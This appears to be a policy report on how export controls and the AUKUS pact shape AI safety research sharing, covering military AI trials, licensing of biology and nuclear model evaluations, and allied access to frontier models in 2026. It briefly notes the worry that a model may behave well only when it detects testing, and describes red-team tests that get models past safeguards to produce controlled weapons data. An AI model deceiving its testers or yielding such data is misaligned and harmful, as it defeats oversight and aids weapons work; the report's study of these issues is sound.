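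Another argument is that countries that lose access will build or adopt rival systems. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models strengthened the push for "AI sovereignty" and may drive countries towards openly available models, many of them Chinese. She cites Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a group of British companies that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If countries move to different systems, safety findings about American models will be less useful to them, and American evaluators may know less about the models that much of the world uses. Britain is a member of AUKUS, so the British companies' plan suggests that membership did not remove the worry about losing access.

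### Some safety work should stay restricted

Others point out that sharing safety research with the wrong country can be dangerous, whereas both views above treat more sharing as good. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers use this technique to make models safer, but it also makes them more capable, so a country that shares such a method with a rival may strengthen the rival's AI. Tests for weapons-related abilities can also reveal secrets about the weapons, and a hostile partner could hide a weakness in jointly built tools.

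Bucknall and colleagues think some kinds of research are much safer for rivals to share than others. They see more risk in joint work on evaluations than in joint work on ways to verify claims about AI systems, but they do not conclude that rivals should avoid working together.

Lara Thurnherr of King's College London applies similar reasoning to the British and American government institutes that test AI. Thurnherr (2025) proposes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that they share some information with partner institutes by default, decide case by case on some, and share the most sensitive only with particular trusted allies, if at all. Results from pre-release testing belong to the most sensitive group until the model is released. A leak could help a competitor and damage AI companies' trust in the institutes. Companies often give the institutes access voluntarily, so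 an institute that shares too freely may soon have less information to share. The State Department reasoned similarly when it refused to give up control over retransfers under AUKUS.

Thurnherr writes about civilian institutes and does not propose using a defence pact. But anyone who accepts her argument needs a way to decide which allies to trust, and AUKUS provides a ready list backed by vetting and legal penalties. It is less clear whether that list is a good one for AI safety, because Congress and the State Department judged Australia and Britain on how well they protect military technology.

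Greenwalt and Corben write that senior Democrats in Congress opposed a broad exemption because they feared China would obtain American military technology through Australia or Britain. Senator James Risch, a Republican, found this "a little ironic", since China had stolen secrets from the United States and he knew of no public case involving Australia or Britain. But supporters of caution could point to Canada. Washington had cut back Canada's exemption after American missile technology went from there to Iran and China.

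A broader version of the argument treats export controls themselves as a safety measure. In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, the blogger siliconranch argues that chip controls reduce the danger from AI by limiting how many actors can build powerful systems. The post replies to Zilan Qian, who thinks that calling these controls "AI safety" makes it harder for Americans to work with Chinese researchers on other risks. Siliconranch accepts that the controls create winners and losers, and that Chinese researchers have no reason to support them, but thinks controls and cooperation can coexist if different organisations pursue them. The argument supports keeping chips from a rival, but leaves open whether to withhold a method for detecting deception in a model, which the rival could use to make its own systems safer.

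### The pacts make little difference

Much of the research that matters is public, and export controls do not apply to it. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety papers, and has kept that position. Britain is America's closest ally, while China is a rival that belongs to no American defence pact.

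For research that is not public, access often depends on an AI company or a US government decision. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this case about Australia's access to advanced models in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026). Merchant notes that Anthropic left Australian organisations out of the first group to receive a restricted model that was unusually good at cyber security, and that the June 2026 order covered all foreign nationals. A company could also raise its prices or serve larger markets first when computing power is short, and a licence exemption cannot make it grant access.

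Hurel's analysis supports the same conclusion for outside evaluators. She notes that companies, governments and evaluators have no common understanding of how much access a proper test requires, and that each company sets its own terms. She wants published standards that apply across companies and countries. Merchant would have Australia negotiate access directly with the US government and the leading AI companies, using assets such as critical minerals and land for data centres as leverage. She also advises the new Australian AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security evaluations, where it could offer the Americans something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

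Merchant writes mainly about access to AI for security and prosperity, with safety research a smaller part of that subject. Her account also gives a reason to think AUKUS matters indirectly. When the American and Australian leaders met in October 2025, they agreed to develop a technology partnership, made a deal on minerals and reaffirmed defence cooperation under AUKUS. She infers that Australia got into the technology talks because of its value in defence and supply chains. A pact like AUKUS might therefore help its members bargain for the right to test AI models, even though it doesn't grant that right itself.

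Civilian agreements are another reason to doubt the pacts' importance. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia and Britain signed a separate agreement in May 2026 to share expertise on AI risks and how to test AI systems. They would have had less need for it if AUKUS were the natural place for this work. But years of defence cooperation may have made the agreement easier to reach.

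### What would settle the disagreement

Some of these views are compatible. An exemption could speed up sharing among three countries while making a fourth worse off, and some of what the fourth country loses might be work it should not have. The table lists the main disputed points and the findings that would support each view.

| Disputed point | Findings that would count |
|---|---|
| What AI safety work the pacts contain | Joint tests with methods that members later publish would support the view that exemptions speed sharing. Projects with little safety testing would suggest that the pacts matter little. |
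| Whether tests need licences | Cases in which an exemption prevented a delay would support exemptions. If evaluators rarely need a licence, the pacts matter less. |
| Whether membership secures access | If British and Australian evaluators kept access that comparable Japanese and German ones lost, membership has value. If all lost it together, company and government decisions matter more. |
| What sharing gives away | A safety method or test result that clearly helped a rival or an attacker would support restriction. A long record of harmless sharing would weaken the case for it. |
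| Whether other channels suffice | If non-members get confidential findings through safety institutes or companies, the pacts do them little harm. If they get less than before the pact and cannot replace it, exemptions restrict sharing. |
| What history shows | Excluded allies that built rival systems would support the critics of restriction. Secrecy that delayed a dangerous programme would support its defenders, and a small pact that opened to others would support the advocates of exemptions. |

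Britain has one of the strongest government testing bodies in the world, so an AI company might give UK AISI access because of its expertise, whatever pacts Britain belongs to. Australia is a better test of whether pacts affect access because its institute is new. If Australian evaluators gained access sooner than equally experienced ones in Japan, AUKUS would be a more likely explanation, though Australia's intelligence ties with the United States are older than AUKUS and could have the same effect.

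Restriction is harder to detect than delay. A licensing office can count the days an application takes, but it has no record of the doctoral student a professor decided not to hire. Researchers could check how often Australians co-wrote papers with colleagues from non-member countries before and after the new offences took effect in March 2025, and compare the trend with that in a similar country without such a law. This would still miss confidential work. The amendments that Jagadish welcomed also included a review of the legislation after three years, in which reviewers could ask universities directly what they gave up.

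## What AI safety work the defence pacts carry

AUKUS members have tested military AI together since 2023, and some of that work concerns how reliable the systems are. Official announcements and press coverage up to December 2026 describe no joint project on the alignment of general-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots. Their silence is weak evidence about private work. David Nockels, who leads Australia's work on Pillar 2, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of that work is classified. Technical papers from the three countries' defence laboratories may also report more than the public announcements and press coverage do.

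Alignment research would fit poorly in AUKUS Pillar 2, whose mission is to speed up advanced capabilities with "a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities*. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* quotes the AI and autonomy workstream's aim as improving the "speed and precision of decision-making processes" and defending against AI-enabled threats. Safety matters to this work mainly because commanders need systems they can rely on, such as drones that keep working when an enemy jams them.

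### The joint trials

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research body, organised the first trial, which took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. The three countries' AI systems worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets, according to Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial*. The partners also retrained models while the drones were in the air and moved models between different countries' aircraft, which the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists among several world firsts.

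Both feats raise safety questions. A model trained on pictures from one drone's camera may make mistakes with another's, and a model that engineers retrain in flight differs from the one they tested on the ground. The trial established that the partners could swap and retrain models, but that does not show whether the models stayed reliable afterwards, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

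The second trial, in South Australia in late 2023, came closest to safety research. It was called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), where "contested" means that an enemy interferes. The partners wanted to know whether uncrewed vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The UK government said the purpose was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. Both governments described the trial in general terms, and neither appears to have published how often the vehicles failed or which weaknesses remained.

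In 2024 the partners took the same programme, Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies, to Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace and helped a human operator locate, disable and destroy ground targets. The participants, listed in the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, included Dstl, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the US Air Force and Army research laboratories, and contractors such as Deloitte and Cambridge Consultants. A joint team again retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft.

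The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the partners ran AI algorithms in sequence to support target detection and decisions. This makes testing harder, because a mistake by one country's detector can pass into another country's decision aid, and testing each part alone may not reveal it. The British government said the partners had used AI to cut the time needed to identify targets, but it gave no times or error rates. It also said AUKUS develops these technologies in a way that ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control", but it didn't describe any test of that control.

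All three trials took place before the AUKUS licence exemption took effect in September 2024, so the partners were already exchanging trained models under older arrangements. The exemption may have made later exercises easier, especially for companies. Nockels reported nearly 2,500 notifications of licence-free transfers from Australia and more than A$460 million in exports under the scheme, but did not say how much of this was AI.

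The later exercises were closer to operational use. In July 2025 the partners ran AI algorithms on an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft for the first time, to help its crew process submarine-hunting data from all three countries' sonar buoys. They also put jointly developed models on robotic systems to show how these could disrupt an amphibious landing. Late that year, off Australia's east coast, they tested about 30 industry products and worked with the makers during the exercise to fix vulnerabilities. The next large exercise, Maritime Big Play Pacific, is planned for San Diego in October 2026, according to the Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026). *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) describes it as a demonstration of both autonomous and crewed systems.

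### How military testing differs from alignment research

Armed forces usually call this kind of work test, evaluation and assurance. Testing means running a system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging the record against a requirement. Assurance is an argument from that evidence that people can rely on the system for a particular job under particular conditions.

An army that wants an uncrewed truck to carry supplies first defines the roads, weather and kinds of jamming the truck must handle. It then sets a requirement, perhaps that 95 of every 100 trucks arrive without hitting anyone. Engineers test the software in simulation, then on a closed range, and finally in an exercise where another team tries to make it fail. If the truck passes on roads but gets lost in forest, the army can still use it outside forests. After a major software update, engineers must repeat at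 least some of the tests.

A general-purpose model has no such fixed job. Its users may ask it for almost anything, so its developers cannot list in advance the conditions it will face. Alignment researchers also worry that a model may have learned aims its developers did not intend, and that it may behave well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Jamming may defeat the supply truck, but the truck does not detect tests and drive more carefully during them.

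Even so, the two fields share at least three problems.

| Shared problem | In a military trial | In a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the vehicle stay on its route when an enemy interferes with satellite navigation? | Do the safeguards hold when a user words a forbidden request cleverly? |
| Behaviour under new conditions | Does a target detector trained for one country's drone work on another's? | Does a model that behaves well in conversation still do so when it works alone for hours? |
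| Human oversight | Can the operator see a mistake and stop the attack in time? | Can people notice that the model is misleading them, and correct it? |

Military rules already address some AI safety concerns. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons required realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. It also required a weapon to break off an attack or get further human input if it could not complete the attack within the limits its operators intended. Alignment researchers similarly want AI agents to stop and ask when a task goes beyond what the user approved.

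Methods could therefore pass between the fields more easily than results. A good way to decide when a retrained model needs fresh tests would be useful to a chatbot developer as well as a navy, as would an experiment on whether tired operators catch a machine's errors or approve whatever it proposes. But the failure rate of a sonar classifier provides almost no information about deception in a language model. Export controls are also strictest on the details of a particular weapon's failures, while a general method is more likely to be published.

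TORVICE and parts of the other trials count as AI safety research under the broad definition, which includes evaluation. Judging by the public accounts, they contribute little to alignment in the narrower sense.

### The British–American partnership of September 2026

Newer agreements could bring military testing closer to work on general-purpose models. On 22 September 2026 the British government announced that it had begun work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the partnership joins the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also took part in the 2024 trial. The two bodies are to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster, including ones that help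 protect sea lanes and airspace.

The British taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says its leaders have the authority to move quickly. GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment* says it is also exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. The article lists combining intelligence from many sources, automated planning and AI-enabled swarms as early priorities. Planning and intelligence work are plausible uses for large language models. If the taskforce uses them that way, a model that invents a source or hides an error becomes a military problem too.

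It is too early to say how much safety work the partnership will do. The word "trusted" implies some form of assurance, but Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the government has published no timetable, budget or list of projects. Both bodies named are military. Britain's main experts on testing frontier models work at UK AISI. Under the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for the institute moves to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The partnership would gain a lot from these experts' help, but the announcement does not promise it.

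Australia is not part of this arrangement, even though the British government says it builds on AUKUS. The three AUKUS countries evidently do not treat the pact as the only place for work on military AI.

A British agreement with Ukraine, which is outside AUKUS, is more explicit about safety and commits more clearly to assurance research and onward sharing than any of the announcements about Pillar 2. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), issued in August, includes "joint assurance" in the two governments' cooperation and lists AI assurance among the subjects for academic research. It also provides for sharing the results with trusted allies and partners if both sides agree. The declaration is not legally binding, and national export controls still apply.

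### Whether Pillar 2 delivers

A pact that produces few working systems will produce little experience of how they fail. Critics have long complained about Pillar 2's output. In August 2025 Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel called the pillar's priority areas "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. Nockels said in June 2026 that the claim of no progress "could not be further from the truth", citing the exercises held since early 2025.

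Defence ministers had narrowed the focus a few weeks earlier. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) reports that on 30 May they announced Pillar 2's first "signature project", which will deliver payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vessels from 2027. Each country will first develop its own payloads, which the others can buy and fit to their vessels, and joint development will follow. Interchangeable parts need common tests, so the project could produce shared methods for checking autonomous systems, although the ministers did not list this among its aims.

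The most recent assessment is *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published on 3 December 2026 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. In it, Bryce Barros credits Pillar 2 with important mechanisms for cooperation and experiments, but argues that a successful experiment does not by itself give soldiers anything to use. Unless the results inform decisions about development and purchasing, the pillar may generate activity without consistently delivering usable systems.

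Barros proposes that the partners start from a shared operational problem rather than a technology. They would check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better links between their systems could solve it, then direct experiments at whatever gap remains. He would judge success by performance against agreed requirements and the time from an agreed need to first use in the field, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

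The first measure would help safety work, because three armed forces that agree on what a system must do also have to agree on what counts as failure. The public accounts of the trials have not included such a definition. The second measure could hurt safety work, because testing takes time and people running a programme may cut it short to look fast. The effect on safety would largely depend on whether the agreed requirements covered behaviour under attack and human control as well as speed and accuracy.

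The Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity* proposes a more direct remedy, an "AI test and evaluation sandpit" with civilian as well as military uses. It is one of three projects that the paper says Pillar 2 could start immediately. Of all the proposals for Pillar 2, this one would probably do the most for safety research, since a facility with civilian users would have more reason to publish its methods. The pact's recent competitions for companies have been on other subjects, electronic warfare in 2024 and communicating with and controlling undersea vessels in 2025. The 2025 competition drew more than 275 entries.

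### What has reached other countries

Japan has got furthest of the countries outside the pact. Nockels said that Japan had worked with the AUKUS partners on using underwater sound to send instructions to an uncrewed vessel, so that it need not surface. This helps operators control an autonomous vessel, since they must be able to reach it to stop it. But it is a communications project, and Nockels did not mention any exchange of AI models or test results with Japan.

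He also did not give the terms on which Japan took part. The AUKUS exemption does not cover Japanese recipients, so any controlled American data would have needed a separate licence or a government agreement. In September 2024, the AUKUS leaders said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about joining Pillar 2 projects. None of the three appears in Nockels's list, which covers only some of the unclassified work from about the previous year.

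Publication would reach all of these countries at once, with no need to negotiate terms. So far the partners have published announcements, from which an engineer in Seoul can learn that models can move between different countries' drones, but not how to check them after the move. No test protocol, data set or failure analysis from the trials appears to be public. There is therefore little evidence yet to support the hope that allies would test systems together and then release their methods. There is also no sign that, as critics fear, the exemption made the partners withhold safety findings they would otherwise have released.

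By comparison, NATO has many more members and has published more about principles. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use, including reliability and "governability", which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In 2022 the allies created a review board to turn the principles into a certification standard, and their revised 2024 strategy called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance.

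Canada and Germany have a say in that work as NATO members, and Japan and South Korea, which are outside the alliance, can read the principles. NATO membership does not bring licence-free trade in American military technology, so a German laboratory still needs American permission to get the test data behind a certificate if the data fall under the ITAR. Agreeing on a public standard is easier than sharing the evidence that a particular weapon meets it. AUKUS has made more progress on ways for its three members to share such evidence than on a standard that anyone else could use.

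## When testing a model needs an export licence

Before releasing a general-purpose model, AI companies usually test whether it could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into a computer network. These tests are more likely to need an export licence than most other safety research on civilian AI.

Alignment research is less likely than biology testing to need an export licence, mainly because of its subject. A paper on why a model flatters its users describes the model's behaviour, which no control list covers. A biology test deals with pathogens and toxins that the Commerce Control List names individually. Alignment researchers also tend to publish their work, which takes it outside export control, whereas a company has good reason not to publish the questions that got a usable recipe out of its model.

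In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues explained how a company could break the law through such a test, even if all the testers worked for American firms in the United States. The risk comes from deemed exports, because many testers are foreign. The EAR cover unpublished knowledge of how to produce listed pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. Under the ITAR, even an informal conversation about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need the State Department's permission.

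### What a test produces

In a biology evaluation, testers ask the model short questions about biological weapons and hold long conversations with it about designing them. They also give it multi-step tasks, such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and writing a matching laboratory protocol. Throughout, they record how easily they can get past the model's safeguards. This work produces prompts, answers, scoring guides and reports, each of which the law can treat differently.

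Most prompts probably raise no legal problem, because a question such as "how would you grow this virus?" contains no technology. A prompt that gives the model most of an unpublished protocol and asks it to find the mistake is different, because anyone who reads the prompt learns the protocol.

The model's answers are harder to classify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law classifies information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The article reports that the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested models from four leading American developers and had an ITAR specialist help judge the answers. Using only straightforward questions, the testers got every model to produce information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of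 military item. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that models can produce such information but not how often or how accurately they do.

A company cannot assume that a model's answer counts as public just because the model learned from public text. The model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Giving an answer to only one user does not publish it either.

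An expert can take hours to decide whether a single piece of information is controlled, and an automated test may generate thousands of answers. The review can also be circular, because the person best able to judge whether an answer contains a working protocol may be a foreign specialist who needs a licence to read it.

Scoring guides are probably the most sensitive of these documents, because they contain the correct answers. A guide that only repeats published papers should fall outside the EAR, but the regulations may cover one that draws on a specialist's unpublished experience or arranges scattered public facts into a new set of instructions.

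A company can share parts of a report separately. It could probably send the headline result to anyone, but it may need a licence to send some readers an appendix with the full conversations.

Transfers continue after the test if the company has to improve its safeguards, because engineers may need examples of dangerous answers to train a filter. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, notes that export controls may apply to training data and algorithms as well as to models.

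Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking the model to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one, as some tests already do. A protocol for an unlisted organism is less likely to need a licence, but success with the stand-in is weaker evidence about the real pathogen. The control on pathogen technology covers only knowledge of how to produce or dispose of the listed agents, so test questions about how to obtain a sample, or how to get an order past a DNA supplier's screening, may fall outside it.

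### A month for a licence, weeks for a test

One round of testing could need several licences from two agencies, because each foreign tester may need separate permission. Getting permission can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay the release, limit testing to Americans and lose some of the best specialists, or go ahead without permission and risk civil and criminal penalties.

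Restricting the test to Americans doesn't remove all the legal risk. The EAR also forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. An American who persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry that this counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since testing for a danger is very different from building a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm this.

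Companies that plan ahead can manage the delay more easily. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a laboratory with a stable team could apply once and use the same permission for several models. The delay would mainly affect companies that bring in a new outside expert at short notice, perhaps because a model has shown an unexpected ability.

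Foreign employees can also receive controlled information by using an unreleased model, which may be more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence firms already use. Under such a plan, an AI company would log conversations with internal models, screen staff and limit who can use which system. This would help the company find and prevent illegal transfers, but it would not exempt testers from licence requirements.

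The best evidence that these rules trouble companies comes from OpenAI. On 27 October 2025, its chief global affairs officer sent the White House science office a list of requests that included removing "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). He wanted BIS and the State Department either to give general permission for exports related to safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies do not need permission. The request also covered "other sensitive domains", which could include cyber security.

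Neither Lehane nor Bloomfield and colleagues name a test that a licence application delayed. OpenAI also had an interest in lighter regulation, and it used the same document to ask for easier permits for power lines and data centres. The legal risk is therefore clearer than how much safety research it has delayed. Some of the effect would be hard to see in any case, because a company that never invites a foreign specialist files no licence application.

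### A British, a Swiss and a Singaporean tester

Suppose an American laboratory's biology team includes a British, a Swiss and a Singaporean scientist. All three live in the United States on temporary visas and have never held another nationality. The table shows which of them would need a licence to see different kinds of material if no exception applies.

| Material | British tester | Swiss tester | Singaporean tester |
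|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers about a pathogen | No | No | No |
| The model's overall score, with no technical detail | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| An unpublished protocol for producing Nipah virus (EAR) | No | No | Yes |
| An unpublished method for producing ricin or saxitoxin (EAR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical data on anthrax modified for military use (ITAR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

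The difference in the Nipah row comes from membership of the Australia Group, whose 43 members keep common control lists for chemical and biological items. Australia chairs the group, which has no connection with AUKUS. Its members include Britain, Switzerland, Japan, Germany and South Korea, but not Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* requires a licence for technology for producing most listed pathogens, for every destination except the group's members.

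Ricin and saxitoxin are exceptions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Technology for producing either toxin needs a licence for every destination, including Britain, Canada and Australia. One example from Bloomfield and colleagues is a Canadian tester who writes prompts to get a ricin recipe out of a model. Sharing an unpublished recipe with that tester would need a licence, even though Canada belongs to the Australia Group.

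The country chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* has an X for each type of control that requires a licence for a given country. In March 2026 Britain had one X, Switzerland four and Singapore ten. Britain's X is for the type covering the two toxins. Switzerland has the same X, and its other three are for different kinds of technology. Under the EAR, the Swiss scientist therefore faces the same licence rules for a biology test as the British one, although Britain belongs to AUKUS and Switzerland does not.

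This equal treatment dates from December 2023. Before then, even the British scientist would have needed a licence for the Nipah protocol. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) reports that in 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications to export pathogens, toxins and related technology to Australia Group members and refused none. It concluded that these exports carried little risk because every member enforced similar controls of its own. Most of those applications probably had nothing to do with AI, but the change now helps AI testers too. It is good evidence that an exemption can remove delay without giving up much control, since the bureau had been approving these exports anyway. The exemption also covers far more countries than AUKUS does.

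AUKUS makes little difference to military biology either, because the ITAR exemptions for allies don't cover biological agents. All three scientists would need permission to see the anthrax data, though the British scientist might get an answer sooner because the State Department gives British applications priority.

Without a licence, the Singaporean scientist could still work from published material, write questions from her own knowledge and run tasks that use harmless organisms, as long as the answers she saw contained no controlled information. The laboratory could meanwhile apply for a licence that lasts several years.

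Bloomfield and colleagues point to another option for government evaluators under the EAR, a licence exception for foreign ministries and agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons. UK AISI might qualify if it used the information for official purposes and met the other conditions. A private evaluator in London could not use the exception for its own commercial work.

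### Chemical, nuclear and cyber tests

In chemical tests, too, sharing technology for producing the ingredients of chemical weapons, or designs of plants that would make them, with countries outside the Australia Group requires a licence. The Swiss scientist could therefore see an unpublished method for making such an ingredient, but the Singaporean could see it only with permission.

For tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, the licence rules depend on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The EAR's strictest nuclear controls apply to every destination except the group's members, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* leaves three members, China, Russia and Belarus, off the favoured list. Britain and Switzerland are on the list. Singapore is outside the group, so a Singaporean scientist would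 again need a licence that the British and Swiss scientists would not.

These rules cover equipment and knowledge with civilian uses, such as precision machine tools. The Atomic Energy Act also covers information about designing or making nuclear weapons, and makes it secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government declassifies it. An export licence does not give anyone access to this information. A person needs a security clearance and an official reason to see it, so an American tester without a clearance is barred from it, as the Singaporean is.

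It is less clear how the Act applies to a weapon design that a model works out from public physics. Its wording covers information from any source, but punishing people for ideas they developed without secret documents raises a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, discuss the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and argue that the US Constitution significantly limits what the government could do in this area.

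Anthropic has dealt with the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the agency had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's specialists already know the secrets, so they can judge how dangerous a model's answers are and tell the company what warning signs to look for without revealing a weapon design.

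Other countries would find this arrangement hard to copy. Britain has its own nuclear weapons specialists, but a Swiss or Singaporean institute has none to consult, so it would have to rely on the American government's judgement or test only for knowledge that is already public.

Export rules are often easier to meet for cyber tests. The EAR control some software for creating and delivering hacking tools, along with related technology, but make a licence exception for cyber security items. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* (2024) includes the end of that exception, which does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. An evaluator who attacks their own simulated network has that permission, so they could often share the attack software with a foreign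 colleague, depending on who the colleague works for. Sharing a tool that breaks into other people's systems is riskier, because the sender has to consider how the recipient will use it.

### Proposed safe harbours

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to start by issuing guidance. The agencies would confirm that genuine biosecurity tests serve national security, explain which licences to use (including multi-year ones) and guarantee response times. BIS would also state that running such a test does not break the rule against helping a weapons programme.

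The second remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. It would be an exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organisations could work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without a licence for each transfer. In return, they would screen their staff, follow security procedures, keep records for the government and accept regular audits. The agencies would also deal with similar problems in chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time.

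Lehane's looser version is limited to vetted personnel but does not mention audits, record-keeping or particular countries. It would be better for the Singaporean scientist, but it would give the company more discretion over whom to trust with instructions for making a weapon.

The effect would depend largely on which countries the agencies considered low-risk. If they used the Australia Group's membership, the EAR exception would add little for biology, because nationals of member countries already need no licence for most pathogens. It would help mainly with ricin and saxitoxin. The ITAR exemption would help the British and Swiss scientists much more, but neither would help the Singaporean. A list that included Singapore would do more to spread safety research beyond the usual allies.

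Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the company behind it may be responsible for an illegal export. Just Security reaches the same conclusion for models that the developer runs itself, and adds that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the company, because civil liability does not depend on intent. This risk gives companies a reason to find out what a model can reveal before releasing it.

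A safe harbour could preserve companies' incentive to test by protecting what testers share with each other while leaving the company liable for the released model's output to the public. Without one, the law could discourage some of the tests it otherwise encourages. A company that skipped a test could still face civil liability, but it would avoid the more immediate risk of sharing the results with a colleague who isn't allowed to receive them.

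The best-known American measures of 2026 dealt with access to the models themselves. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review that lets the US government examine powerful models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Such a review may give companies another reason to test, but it does not by itself permit them to share the results with a foreign evaluator.

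On 26 June the government eased its separate order on Anthropic's models, exempting the company's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for one specialised model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The government can evidently set aside the nationality rule quickly. But this exemption relaxed a new restriction on one company's model, and did not settle whether a tester at another company may read a dangerous answer.

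Ordinary rulemaking could provide a wider solution. The State Department's review of the Munitions List also covers licence exemptions, so it could create the ITAR half of the safe harbour. BIS would have to decide separately on the EAR half. Until a rule or a private answer from the agencies covers a company's case, the company's lawyers have to decide what each member of the test team may see.

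## Whether allied evaluators kept access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice restricted foreign access to American frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In June it issued an export control order with no exception for AUKUS partners. In September, according to press reports, it asked companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. UK AISI probably had no access to Anthropic's newest models for part of June, and it did not receive the company's next model before release.

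### What British evaluators had before June

Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, before deploying it in April. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. It was the first to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI reported that Anthropic later gave it a newer version, which became the first model to complete the attacks on both of its simulated networks.

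On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

UK AISI also had early access to Mythos and Fable. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also names the institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

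### The order of 12 June

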